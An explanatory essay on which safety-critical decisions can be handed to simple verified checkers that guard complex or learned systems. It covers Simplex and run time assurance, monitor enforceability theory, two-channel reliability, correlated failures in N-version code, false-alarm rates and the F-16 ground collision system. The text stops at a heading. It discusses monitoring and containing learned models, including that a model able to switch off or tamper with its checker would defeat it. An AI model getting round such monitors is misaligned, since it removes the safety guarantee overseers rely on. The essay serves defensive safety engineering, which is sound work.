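# Which Safety-Critical AI Decisions Can Be Delegated to Narrow Automated Checkers

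## What a narrow checker is and when it might be trusted

A narrow automated checker is a small program that tests one stated condition and can allow, block or replace an action that a more complex system proposes. For example, a checker can enforce the rule "Never descend below this altitude" by comparing the altimeter reading with a fixed number, which takes a few lines of code, and commanding a climb if the aircraft is too low. "Do not harm the patient" is harder to check because a program would need a diagnosis, a prediction of what each treatment is likely to do, and a judgment about how much pain or risk is worth accepting for a cure, and doctors disagree about all three.

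Deciding what to delegate to checkers has become urgent because engineers now build learned models into cars, aircraft and medical equipment. These models get their behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules, and their developers usually cannot explain that behaviour in detail. Developers may not need a full explanation if a checker, which is a simpler program, reliably stops the model's dangerous actions, because the model then does not have to be right every time.

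### The main system and its checker

The division of labour is older than computing. Railways needed signalling procedures to keep two trains off the same track, and engineers later built such procedures into interlocks, mechanisms that physically prevent a dangerous combination of settings. Digital computers then took over much of the work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers in this tradition separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the useful work, and keep the protective parts small because those need the most scrutiny. Nuclear plants usually have a control system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that intervenes when the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system.

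In control software, this arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed using it in 1998 to upgrade control systems while they run. It pairs a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified with a simple one that has. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a small verified module, which prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. When the fast program finishes, the module checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains,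 and the worst outcome for the user is a delay. Sha notes that the guarantee would hold even if a person took the place of the fast program.

Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists because often nobody can say whether a single command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the system would still be within its stability margin after obeying the command. The checker rejects commands that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is sophisticated and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft inside the region where the older laws can fly it stably.

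Aviation now has a standard for the same pattern, called run time assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe its revision for unmanned aircraft in *ASTM F3269*. In the revised standard, a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions surround an untrusted "complex function". Terms vary by field (monitor, guard, gate, shield, safety filter), but the parts are much the same. Here, the main system is the complex system that proposes actions, whether or not it is a learned model. The checker's specification is the exact statement of what it must enforce. The fallback action is what happens when the checker intervenes, such as a climb, a hard stop, a refusal or a return to the 747's control laws. Perception means turning raw sensor data into claims about the world, such as "a pedestrian is ahead".

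The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold, which always includes more than the checker's own code. In the sorting example, it includes the slow program, the verified module, the timer and the software that keeps the fast program from overwriting any of them. Sha therefore asks engineers to verify three properties of the whole arrangement: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs on time, and it still works under every fault the designers assumed possible.

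### Why testing alone falls short

Testing alone can be enough for developers to trust the main system without a checker when a modest failure rate is acceptable, but not when the system must meet the much lower rates that regulators expect of airliners.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such failure condition must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s, who put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They divided the resulting one in ten million among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA still treats the figure as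 a guideline for judgment, and meeting it on paper is not enough. The guidance also requires that no single failure be catastrophic.

To demonstrate this rate by testing, a manufacturer would need about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or roughly 115,000 years. This estimate follows from Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb that a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nothing else is known about it. Testing a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century.

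Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had reached the same conclusion decades earlier in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average. They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, successive fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to below 0.001, but a flight system that reads its inputs ten times a second would need a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the program's trend continued, reaching that level would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions and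 combine their outputs by majority vote. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates.

Airliners do get certified, though, and have an excellent safety record, because engineers do not rely on tests alone. They know why the design works, document the reasons, and review the code against them, so testing only has to add to existing confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that with strong prior confidence of this kind, a period of failure-free operation supports a prediction of failure-free operation for about ten times as long. A new aircraft type with few planes in service might need assurance for 100,000 hours in its first year, which would take 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. Each year of service then adds evidence for the next.

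Learned models lack that prior confidence, for reasons given in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Training rarely removes every error even on the training data, and success there does not guarantee success on new inputs. A model is unreliable on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and it has difficulty detecting them. Engineers cannot find these gaps by inspecting the model's internals. Small deliberate changes to an image can also cause absurd mistakes. In a well-known case, a model classified a picture of a school bus as an ostrich after changes invisible to the human eye. On a standard image-recognition test, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, and the report calls the gap between that and the failure rates of critical systems "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose,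 because misclassifying an image need not cause a crash and a vehicle sees the same object many times. But the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, and a model can repeat the same mistake each time it sees the object.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI pose no immediate threat to life and need only modest confidence, which well-designed statistical testing might provide. The billion-hour problem applies only where a single failure can kill and the system will make the decision an enormous number of times.

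### Guarding the model or trusting it

For those decisions, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches, which they call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives. Under the dependability perspective, engineers surround the learned model with conventional components that they understand almost completely, and base the safety claim on those components, not on the model behaving well. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they gather evidence about the model itself through careful choice of training data, testing, analysis and restrictions on what it may do. A practical design can fall anywhere on the spectrum between the two.

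The case for guards is strongest where a guard can get the information it needs without a learned model. For example, an unmanned aircraft may have to stay inside a fixed block of airspace, called a "geofence". Conventional navigation equipment locates the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays, even if the software that normally flies it is opaque.

A guard that checks a self-driving car's actions must know where other road users are, and usually only a learned perception system can locate them in enough detail. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model" of the world. If perception misses a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified guard will approve the collision. Designers can give the guard its own simpler sensors, but the car will then brake late and abruptly. They can also change the task, for example by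 running an automated shuttle bus on a dedicated track, where it has much less need to recognise pedestrians than on a shared street.

Supporters of the trustworthiness approach reasonably reply that a guard that understands more of the scene can act earlier and more gently, and that understanding a street scene currently requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree. Their preferred designs put a learned safety layer in front of a simple backup so that the backup's crude interventions become rare, but the guarantee still depends on the backup. They doubt that evidence about learned models can yet support such a guarantee in most critical applications. Models have become much more capable since they wrote in 2024, but better average performance does not provide what they found missing, an explanation of why a model behaves safely in all circumstances.

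### Six conditions for delegation

These sources suggest six conditions that a decision should meet before anyone delegates it to a checker, though none lists them in this form. The conditions are provisional, and later sections test them against cases.

A narrow checker first needs a rule that someone can state exactly. A hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine can refuse any dose that would take the past hour's total above a set limit. This rule is state-decidable, meaning that the proposed action and the recorded facts settle it without interpretation. A rule that allows "enough to relieve the pain" is not state-decidable, because someone has to judge what is enough. An exact rule can still be a bad one. A rule that an aircraft must never fly below a minimum altitude would prevent it from landing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports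 no accident of a modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements; the problems were in the requirements.

The checker must also be able to observe the relevant facts independently of the main system. A reactor's protection system does this with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, and needs no detailed picture of the core. A checker that relies on the main system to determine whether the road is clear will repeat the main system's mistakes. The aviation standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe therefore requires a trusted component to test unassured data for consistency before it reaches the checker.

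Every action has to pass through the checker. An interlock that cuts the power when someone opens the front gate of a machine press does not protect a worker who reaches in from the back. In Sha's sorting example, the fast program can reach the list only through one module, which it cannot tamper with.

There must be a safe fallback whenever the checker might intervene. Stopping is usually an option for a train but not for an aircraft in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues require both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the larger system safe at every point where the complex function operates. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation there. The monitor must also act early enough for the recovery function to work.

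Engineers must be able to verify the checker to a demanding standard. The same aviation rules require it to meet the level of assurance that the function it bounds would otherwise have needed. This is feasible only if checking a result is much easier than producing it, as when a single pass through a list shows that it is in order. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for just such tasks. If the checker needs a large learned model of its own, engineers again have to verify a large learned model, which the checker was meant to avoid.

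Finally, people have to be able to tolerate the checker's false alarms, which are interventions against safe actions. People take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast. A designer can usually reduce false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but this increases missed hazards, the dangerous actions that the checker fails to stop. Nuclear operators face the same tradeoff. An emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, and the limitation system is useful partly because it makes shutdowns rare.

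## What theory says a checker can enforce

A rule can be precise even if no checker can enforce it. "Never send a message before a manager approves it" and "Answer every request eventually" are equally precise. A checker can enforce the approval rule by blocking any message that has no approval on record. It cannot enforce the answering rule, because the program could still answer a request however long it has waited, so there is never a moment when the program has broken the rule.

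### Rules a checker can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) determines which rules a checker can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Such a checker has information about what the program has done and is about to do, but not about what it will do later or would have done with different inputs.

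Schneider argues that a rule must meet three requirements for a checker to enforce it. Each run must obey or break the rule by itself, because the checker observes only one run. Every beginning of an acceptable run must also be acceptable, because the program might halt before later steps can correct a bad stretch. Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, because the checker has to act at some point. Computer scientists call rules that meet these requirements safety properties, a term that covers any rule that some identifiable bad thing never happens, whether or not anyone could get hurt. "Answer every request eventually" is a liveness property, meaning that any unfinished run could still continue in a way that satisfies it.

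One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which keeps it from leaking the contents. The checker only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the checker stops the program the next time it tries to send a message. More complicated safety properties need more memory, but the method is the same. Designers can also run several checkers side by side, and the program then has to obey all of their rules.

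Secrecy is harder to enforce because it depends on a comparison between runs. A program that always prints 7 reveals nothing, but one that prints 7 only when the user's password starts with 7 leaks part of the password. A checker that watches one run cannot tell these programs apart when both print 7. Fairness often depends on a similar comparison. Whether a lender's software discriminated against an applicant may depend on what it would have decided about someone identical except for their sex, and the record does not show that decision.

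When a policy is not a safety property, designers can enforce a stricter rule that is one. The ban on sending after reading a file is such a rule, but it also blocks harmless messages. Schneider points out that the strictest rule permits nothing and so prevents every violation. False alarms of this kind come from the choice of rule, so better programming of the checker will not remove them.

Adding a deadline can similarly turn a requirement into a safety property. For example, a violation of "Answer every request within ten seconds" can be detected once ten seconds pass without an answer. But Schneider shows that a checker cannot enforce this property by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Basin et al. (2012) later extended the theory to separate the actions a checker can prevent from those it can only observe. This distinction matters for physical machines,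 where a checker can block a steering command but can only observe a gust of wind.

As in Sha's sorting example, the program must not be able to alter the checker or get around it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule's definition of "send" must include them all.

### What a checker gains by editing actions

Many real checkers do more than stop a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied checkers that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. They model such a checker mathematically as an edit automaton. Its output must always obey the rule, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule.

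Suppose a program transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another, and the rule is that every withdrawal must have its deposit. A checker that can only stop the program must either allow the withdrawal, after which the program may crash before making the deposit, or forbid it, which prevents all transfers. An editing checker can hold back the withdrawal until the program requests the deposit, then carry out both. Ligatti and colleagues prove that editing checkers can enforce everything simpler checkers can, as well as some liveness properties and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties.

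A checker can hold back an entry in a bank's records without harm, but a car's checker cannot hold back a steering command until the next ten arrive. Editing actions also does not help with secrecy or fairness, because the checker still has access to only one run, which is not enough to check either property.

The only safety property that a program can test but no checker can enforce is the rule that counts everything as a violation, including doing nothing. In practice, an aircraft with no safe fallback can come close to this case.

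The checker must also be able to compute its answer. The rule "Never install a program that could ever delete this file" requires it to determine whether any possible run of the program would delete the file, and no algorithm can do that correctly for all programs. A checker enforcing "Block any attempt to delete this file" only has to examine the program's next step. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider show in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that analysing a program before it runs can enforce only rules that an algorithm can always decide from the program's text, while a monitor that has the text and also watches the run can enforce strictly more.

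### When checking is easier than finding

A check must be computable, but it must also be easier than the original task. The best candidates for delegation are problems whose answers take a lot of work to find but little to check, like the sorted list in the previous section.

A hospital rota is another example. If each of 60 shifts can go to any of 20 nurses, there are about 10⁷⁸ possible rotas, and a program may need a clever search to find one that fits everyone's rest periods and qualifications. A simple program can check a finished rota by going through the 60 shifts and applying each rule.

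When an answer is not obviously correct, whoever found it can supply a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. Schneider describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a security rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but writing the proof can take a great deal of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), which proposes certificates for self-driving cars, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers wrote some 200,000 lines of proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years.

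Checking an answer is often no easier than finding one when the claim is about all possible answers. A program can easily check that a rota obeys the rules, but the claim that no rota could do so with fewer night shifts covers all 10⁷⁸ possible rotas, and a certificate for it may be impractically long. Likewise, checking that a drug is not on a patient's allergy list is much easier than checking that no other drug would be better.

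Checking an output is also not much easier than producing it when the checker has to interpret the world itself. If a learned model reports that a camera image contains no pedestrians, a program that checks the report against the image has to look for pedestrians, which is the same task the model performed.

### A complex system backed by a simple one

The theory so far assumes that the checker works. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, asked how much safety a checker adds when nobody can be certain that it works.

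Their question came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, or "channels", either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no dangerous faults.

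Littlewood and Rushby measure the complex channel, A, by the probability p_A that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. They measure the simple channel, B, by the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. A can fail on one demand and work on the next, but whether B is perfect depends on its design and doesn't change between demands.

If A works, the reactor shuts down. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever A does. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives an upper bound:

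P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= p_A × p_B

The last line holds because, once p_A is known, learning that B's design has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on this demand.

Suppose A fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect. The system then fails on at most 1 in 10 million demands. The figure for B means that if engineers designed and verified 1,000 such channels to the same standard, about one would contain a dangerous fault. It is not the share of demands on which B fails.

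Both figures are within the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. They think testing can support a claim of about 1 in 10,000 for A, if the test cases come up as often as they would in real operation. For B, a combination of simple design, testing and formal proof might support a figure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If B fails even once during final testing, engineers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it.

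The result is encouraging for using a learned model as the main system, A, because the bound depends on how often A fails, and nobody has to explain why it fails. But the tests must resemble the conditions in which the model will operate, which is hard to ensure on a public road. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this argument only when the guard, B, uses no machine learning, even to perceive its surroundings.

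### Doubts about the numbers

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the assessor should worry about B too. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term, C, for the probability that some shared problem defeats both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

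P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates excluding shared problems. Guidance for Britain's civil nuclear industry recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for such problems. With that value for C, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 10 million to slightly more than 1 in 100,000. The shared problems contribute about a hundred times as much as the product, so making B ten times more trustworthy would barely change the total. The engineers would do better to re-examine the requirements and anything else that both channels rely on.

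Littlewood and Rushby also describe how to combine levels of confidence, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 percent confident in the figure for A and 90 percent confident in the figure for B can be at least 85 percent confident in the combined figure of 1 in 10 million, but that leaves up to 15 percent doubt, which is large for such a small number.

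A fuel emergency in 2005 shows how one mistaken idea can disable both a control system and its monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel-control computers, and the one the system rated healthier was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer acted on those warnings only if both control computers had failed. The control system and the handling of the warnings both relied on the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers silenced the device to avoid false alarms.

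The product p_A × p_B covers only missed hazards. Adding a checker also increases the separate risk of needless interventions. When a checker supervises a main system, nothing else can prevent it from intervening needlessly, so if doing so could cause serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby want very strong evidence that it will not happen. They suggest a probability of imperfection of about 1 in a million, or weaker evidence if testing also shows that even a faulty checker would rarely intervene without cause.

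Even a checker that follows its specification perfectly can intervene at the wrong time if the specification is a poor guide to danger. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and trigger an automatic reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered the reset and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank.

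### Why two ordinary programs are different

Applying the same multiplication to two complex programs can underestimate how often they fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 percent of demands are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in a million. But even if their failures on the hard demands are independent, both programs fail on 1 in 100 of those, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands, which is a hundred times the multiplied rate.

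The probability that two programs both fail on a demand is generally the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the same demands are difficult for both. Assessors rarely know this covariance. Littlewood and Rushby avoid needing it when one channel is possibly perfect, because a perfect channel would not fail on any demand, hard or easy.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and did not let them discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so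 that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that about 127 such cases would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision.

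Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so they did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the study, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A recent replication makes it harder to blame the students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the acceptance test. When these programs were run on a million cases, two or more failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of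 a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues also found that majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they regard as strong evidence that the method is useful. But the average overstates the typical benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two members of a trio could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, similarly found that across 224 programming problems, voting gave less than half of the improvement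 that independent failures would have given, and less than a third when all the programs came from the same model.

Backing up one complex program with another therefore usually helps, but nobody can calculate by how much from their separate failure rates.

### False alarms when hazards are rare

A checker with low error rates can still be wrong nearly every time it blocks an action. Suppose a main system proposes 10 million actions, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. A checker that catches 99 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of the safe ones would block 99 dangerous actions and about 10,000 safe ones.

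| | Checker intervenes | Checker allows the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe actions | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The checker intervenes about 10,100 times, and only 99 of those interventions, roughly 1 percent, prevent anything dangerous. Safe actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that wrongly blocking even a small fraction of them produces far more false alarms than real catches. Catching every dangerous action would add only one more real catch. For half of the interventions to be justified, the checker would have to block no more than about 1 in 100,000 safe actions, which is about how often dangerous actions occur.

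Improving the main system makes this problem worse. If a better model proposes a tenth as many dangerous actions and the checker stays the same, the checker catches about 10 real hazards and raises the same 10,000 false alarms. The whole system is safer, but a person investigating the checker's interventions will now find a real hazard in about one of every thousand.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens when the checker intervenes. In the original example, it intervenes needlessly about a hundred times for each dangerous action it prevents, and with the better model it does so about a thousand times. Even a thousand may be acceptable if a program just has to wait a second and try again, but a hundred could cause more crashes than the checker prevents if each intervention means braking hard on a motorway.

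## Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground, pulls it up, and gives control back to the pilot. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014. The checker here oversees a human pilot, but it works without information about how the pilot makes decisions, so the same design could guard a learned model.

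On 5 May 2016, a student pilot training over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on checkers of this kind. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student woke up and pulled back on the controls, but the recovery had already started.

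The spoken warnings could not help an unconscious pilot. The US Navy's Super Hornets have long had a system that only warns, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will begin installing the automatic version.

### How the system recovers a jet

Throughout the flight, Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with the height of the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer. It gets the jet's position and motion from the navigation equipment, and the terrain height from a digital map on board. The system does not intervene while the predicted path clears the terrain and the buffer.

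When the predicted path touches the buffered terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It keeps pulling up until the jet is certain to clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery* that the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over.

The predicted path and the right response are the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target, so the software does not have to determine why the jet is diving.

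### The last moment to recover

A checker that tested only whether a diving jet had broken the rule "do not hit the ground" would always act too late. Hobbs and colleagues address this by defining two sets of states. A state lists everything needed to predict the system's motion, such as its position and velocity.

The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no rule now. The safe set, C_S, contains only those states from which the system can go on obeying the rule forever. For a checker with one fixed fallback, this means:

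C_S = {x : if the fallback starts in state x, the system stays in C_A at all later times}

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in C_A, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it is not in C_S.

For a simplified jet, C_S can be written as a formula. Suppose the jet is at height h above flat ground and sinking at speed v. The recovery takes effect after a delay of t seconds and then gives a constant net upward acceleration a. The jet loses v × t of height during the delay. It then takes v/a seconds to stop sinking, at an average speed of v/2, and so loses another v²/(2a). The two sets are:

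C_A: h ≥ 0

C_S: h ≥ v × t + v²/(2a)

With a sink rate of 150 m/s, a delay of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 40 m/s², the jet loses 75 metres during the delay and 281 metres during the pull-up, about 356 metres in total. A jet still flying at 300 metres would therefore be too low for this recovery to save it. The acceleration is roughly that of a 5 g pull minus gravity. A real recovery needs more height, because the jet has to roll upright first and, in a steep dive, much of the pull acts horizontally rather than upward.

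Doubling the sink rate to 300 m/s raises the height needed from 356 to 1,275 metres, because the second term grows with the square of the speed. The student's jet averaged more than 270 m/s during its fall. No fixed trigger height would suit both dives. A trigger at 356 metres would be far too low for the faster dive, and one at 1,275 metres would rule out much of the low flying that fighter pilots do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, for this reason, Auto GCAS uses the calculated time to impact instead of a set altitude, unlike earlier systems.

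A checker can keep a system inside C_S by calculating, before each action, the state that the action would lead to. If that state is in C_S, the checker allows the action. Otherwise, it starts the fallback. Allowed actions keep the system in C_S by definition, and so does the fallback, so a system that starts in C_S stays there. This works for any main system, including a pilot, a neural network or a random number generator.

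The argument assumes that the predictions are right. Engineers can sometimes work out C_S in advance, as in the formula above, but this is impractical for complicated systems. Auto GCAS instead simulates the recovery during the flight, which only requires checking one path at a time. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run. The simulated path also has to end somewhere the system can safely remain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can keep flying, such as a circle.

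### Why preventing collisions comes third

Auto GCAS had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last even though it was the system's purpose, and Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

The first requirement rules out recoveries that could themselves cause a crash. The system does not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could hit the tanker. It also stays off when the jet is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow, because a pull-up could then make the jet uncontrollable. It does not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. Faulty navigation data, for example, might cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

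Under the second requirement, the system must not activate during landings, when pilots descend on purpose. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. They can also choose between a normal mode and a "min" mode, which has smaller safety buffers for low flying and gives less protection.

Because pilots can switch it off, Auto GCAS does not fully meet the condition that every action must pass through the checker. An off switch that a learned model could operate would be a serious flaw in a checker guarding that model. In the F-16, the switch lets a trained person stop a faulty recovery. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system acted on faulty sensor data, showed that crews need that option. The switch also made pilots trust Auto GCAS more.

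False alarms, or nuisance activations, matter a great deal when pilots can turn a checker off. During a study of the system's introduction, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off. That is only one person's prediction, but even a low rate of false alarms could produce many more false fly-ups than rescues. If 600 jets each flew 200 times a year, one false fly-up per thousand flights would mean 120 a year, about ten times the number of rescues in the system's whole published record.

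The designers had to decide how early the system could activate without being a nuisance to pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the designers decided that an activation counts as nuisance-free if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

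In the simplified example, a jet sinking at 150 m/s covers 225 metres in 1.5 seconds. The checker therefore has to act between 581 and 356 metres, because acting earlier would annoy the pilot and acting later would be fatal. All the errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction have to fit within those 225 metres.

### Rescues and remaining crashes

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the company's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, but the laboratory had earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest rescue in July 2020. The F-22, a stealth fighter, has its own version, and Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and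 its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a confirmed rescue in which the jet was upside down when the software took over.

Deciding what counts as a rescue takes some judgment, since pilots sometimes recover too, as the student did. The instructor was sure that the student could not have woken in time to pull out by himself.

Lockheed Martin and the laboratory also don't list the crashes that happened despite the system, so nobody can calculate a success rate from their counts. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Judging by the system's design, the remaining 2 percent might involve a jet that is too slow to pull up, a failed subsystem, a landing, or a pilot who has chosen the smaller buffers or turned the system off.

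Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and Judson Brohmer, a photographer, died in 2001 when their jet, which did not have the system, flew into the ground. The commander of George's old squadron told Thuloweit that the system could have saved them. According to Shapiro, the technology already worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out how many hours each type of aircraft had flown. After adding those figures, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

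Before the system entered service, the laboratory tested 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights, and none failed. If the tests resembled real emergencies, this record alone supports 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 560 fly-ups would fail. Engineers can be more confident because they also understand the physics and use a recovery they have verified in advance.

### NASA's proof of the pattern

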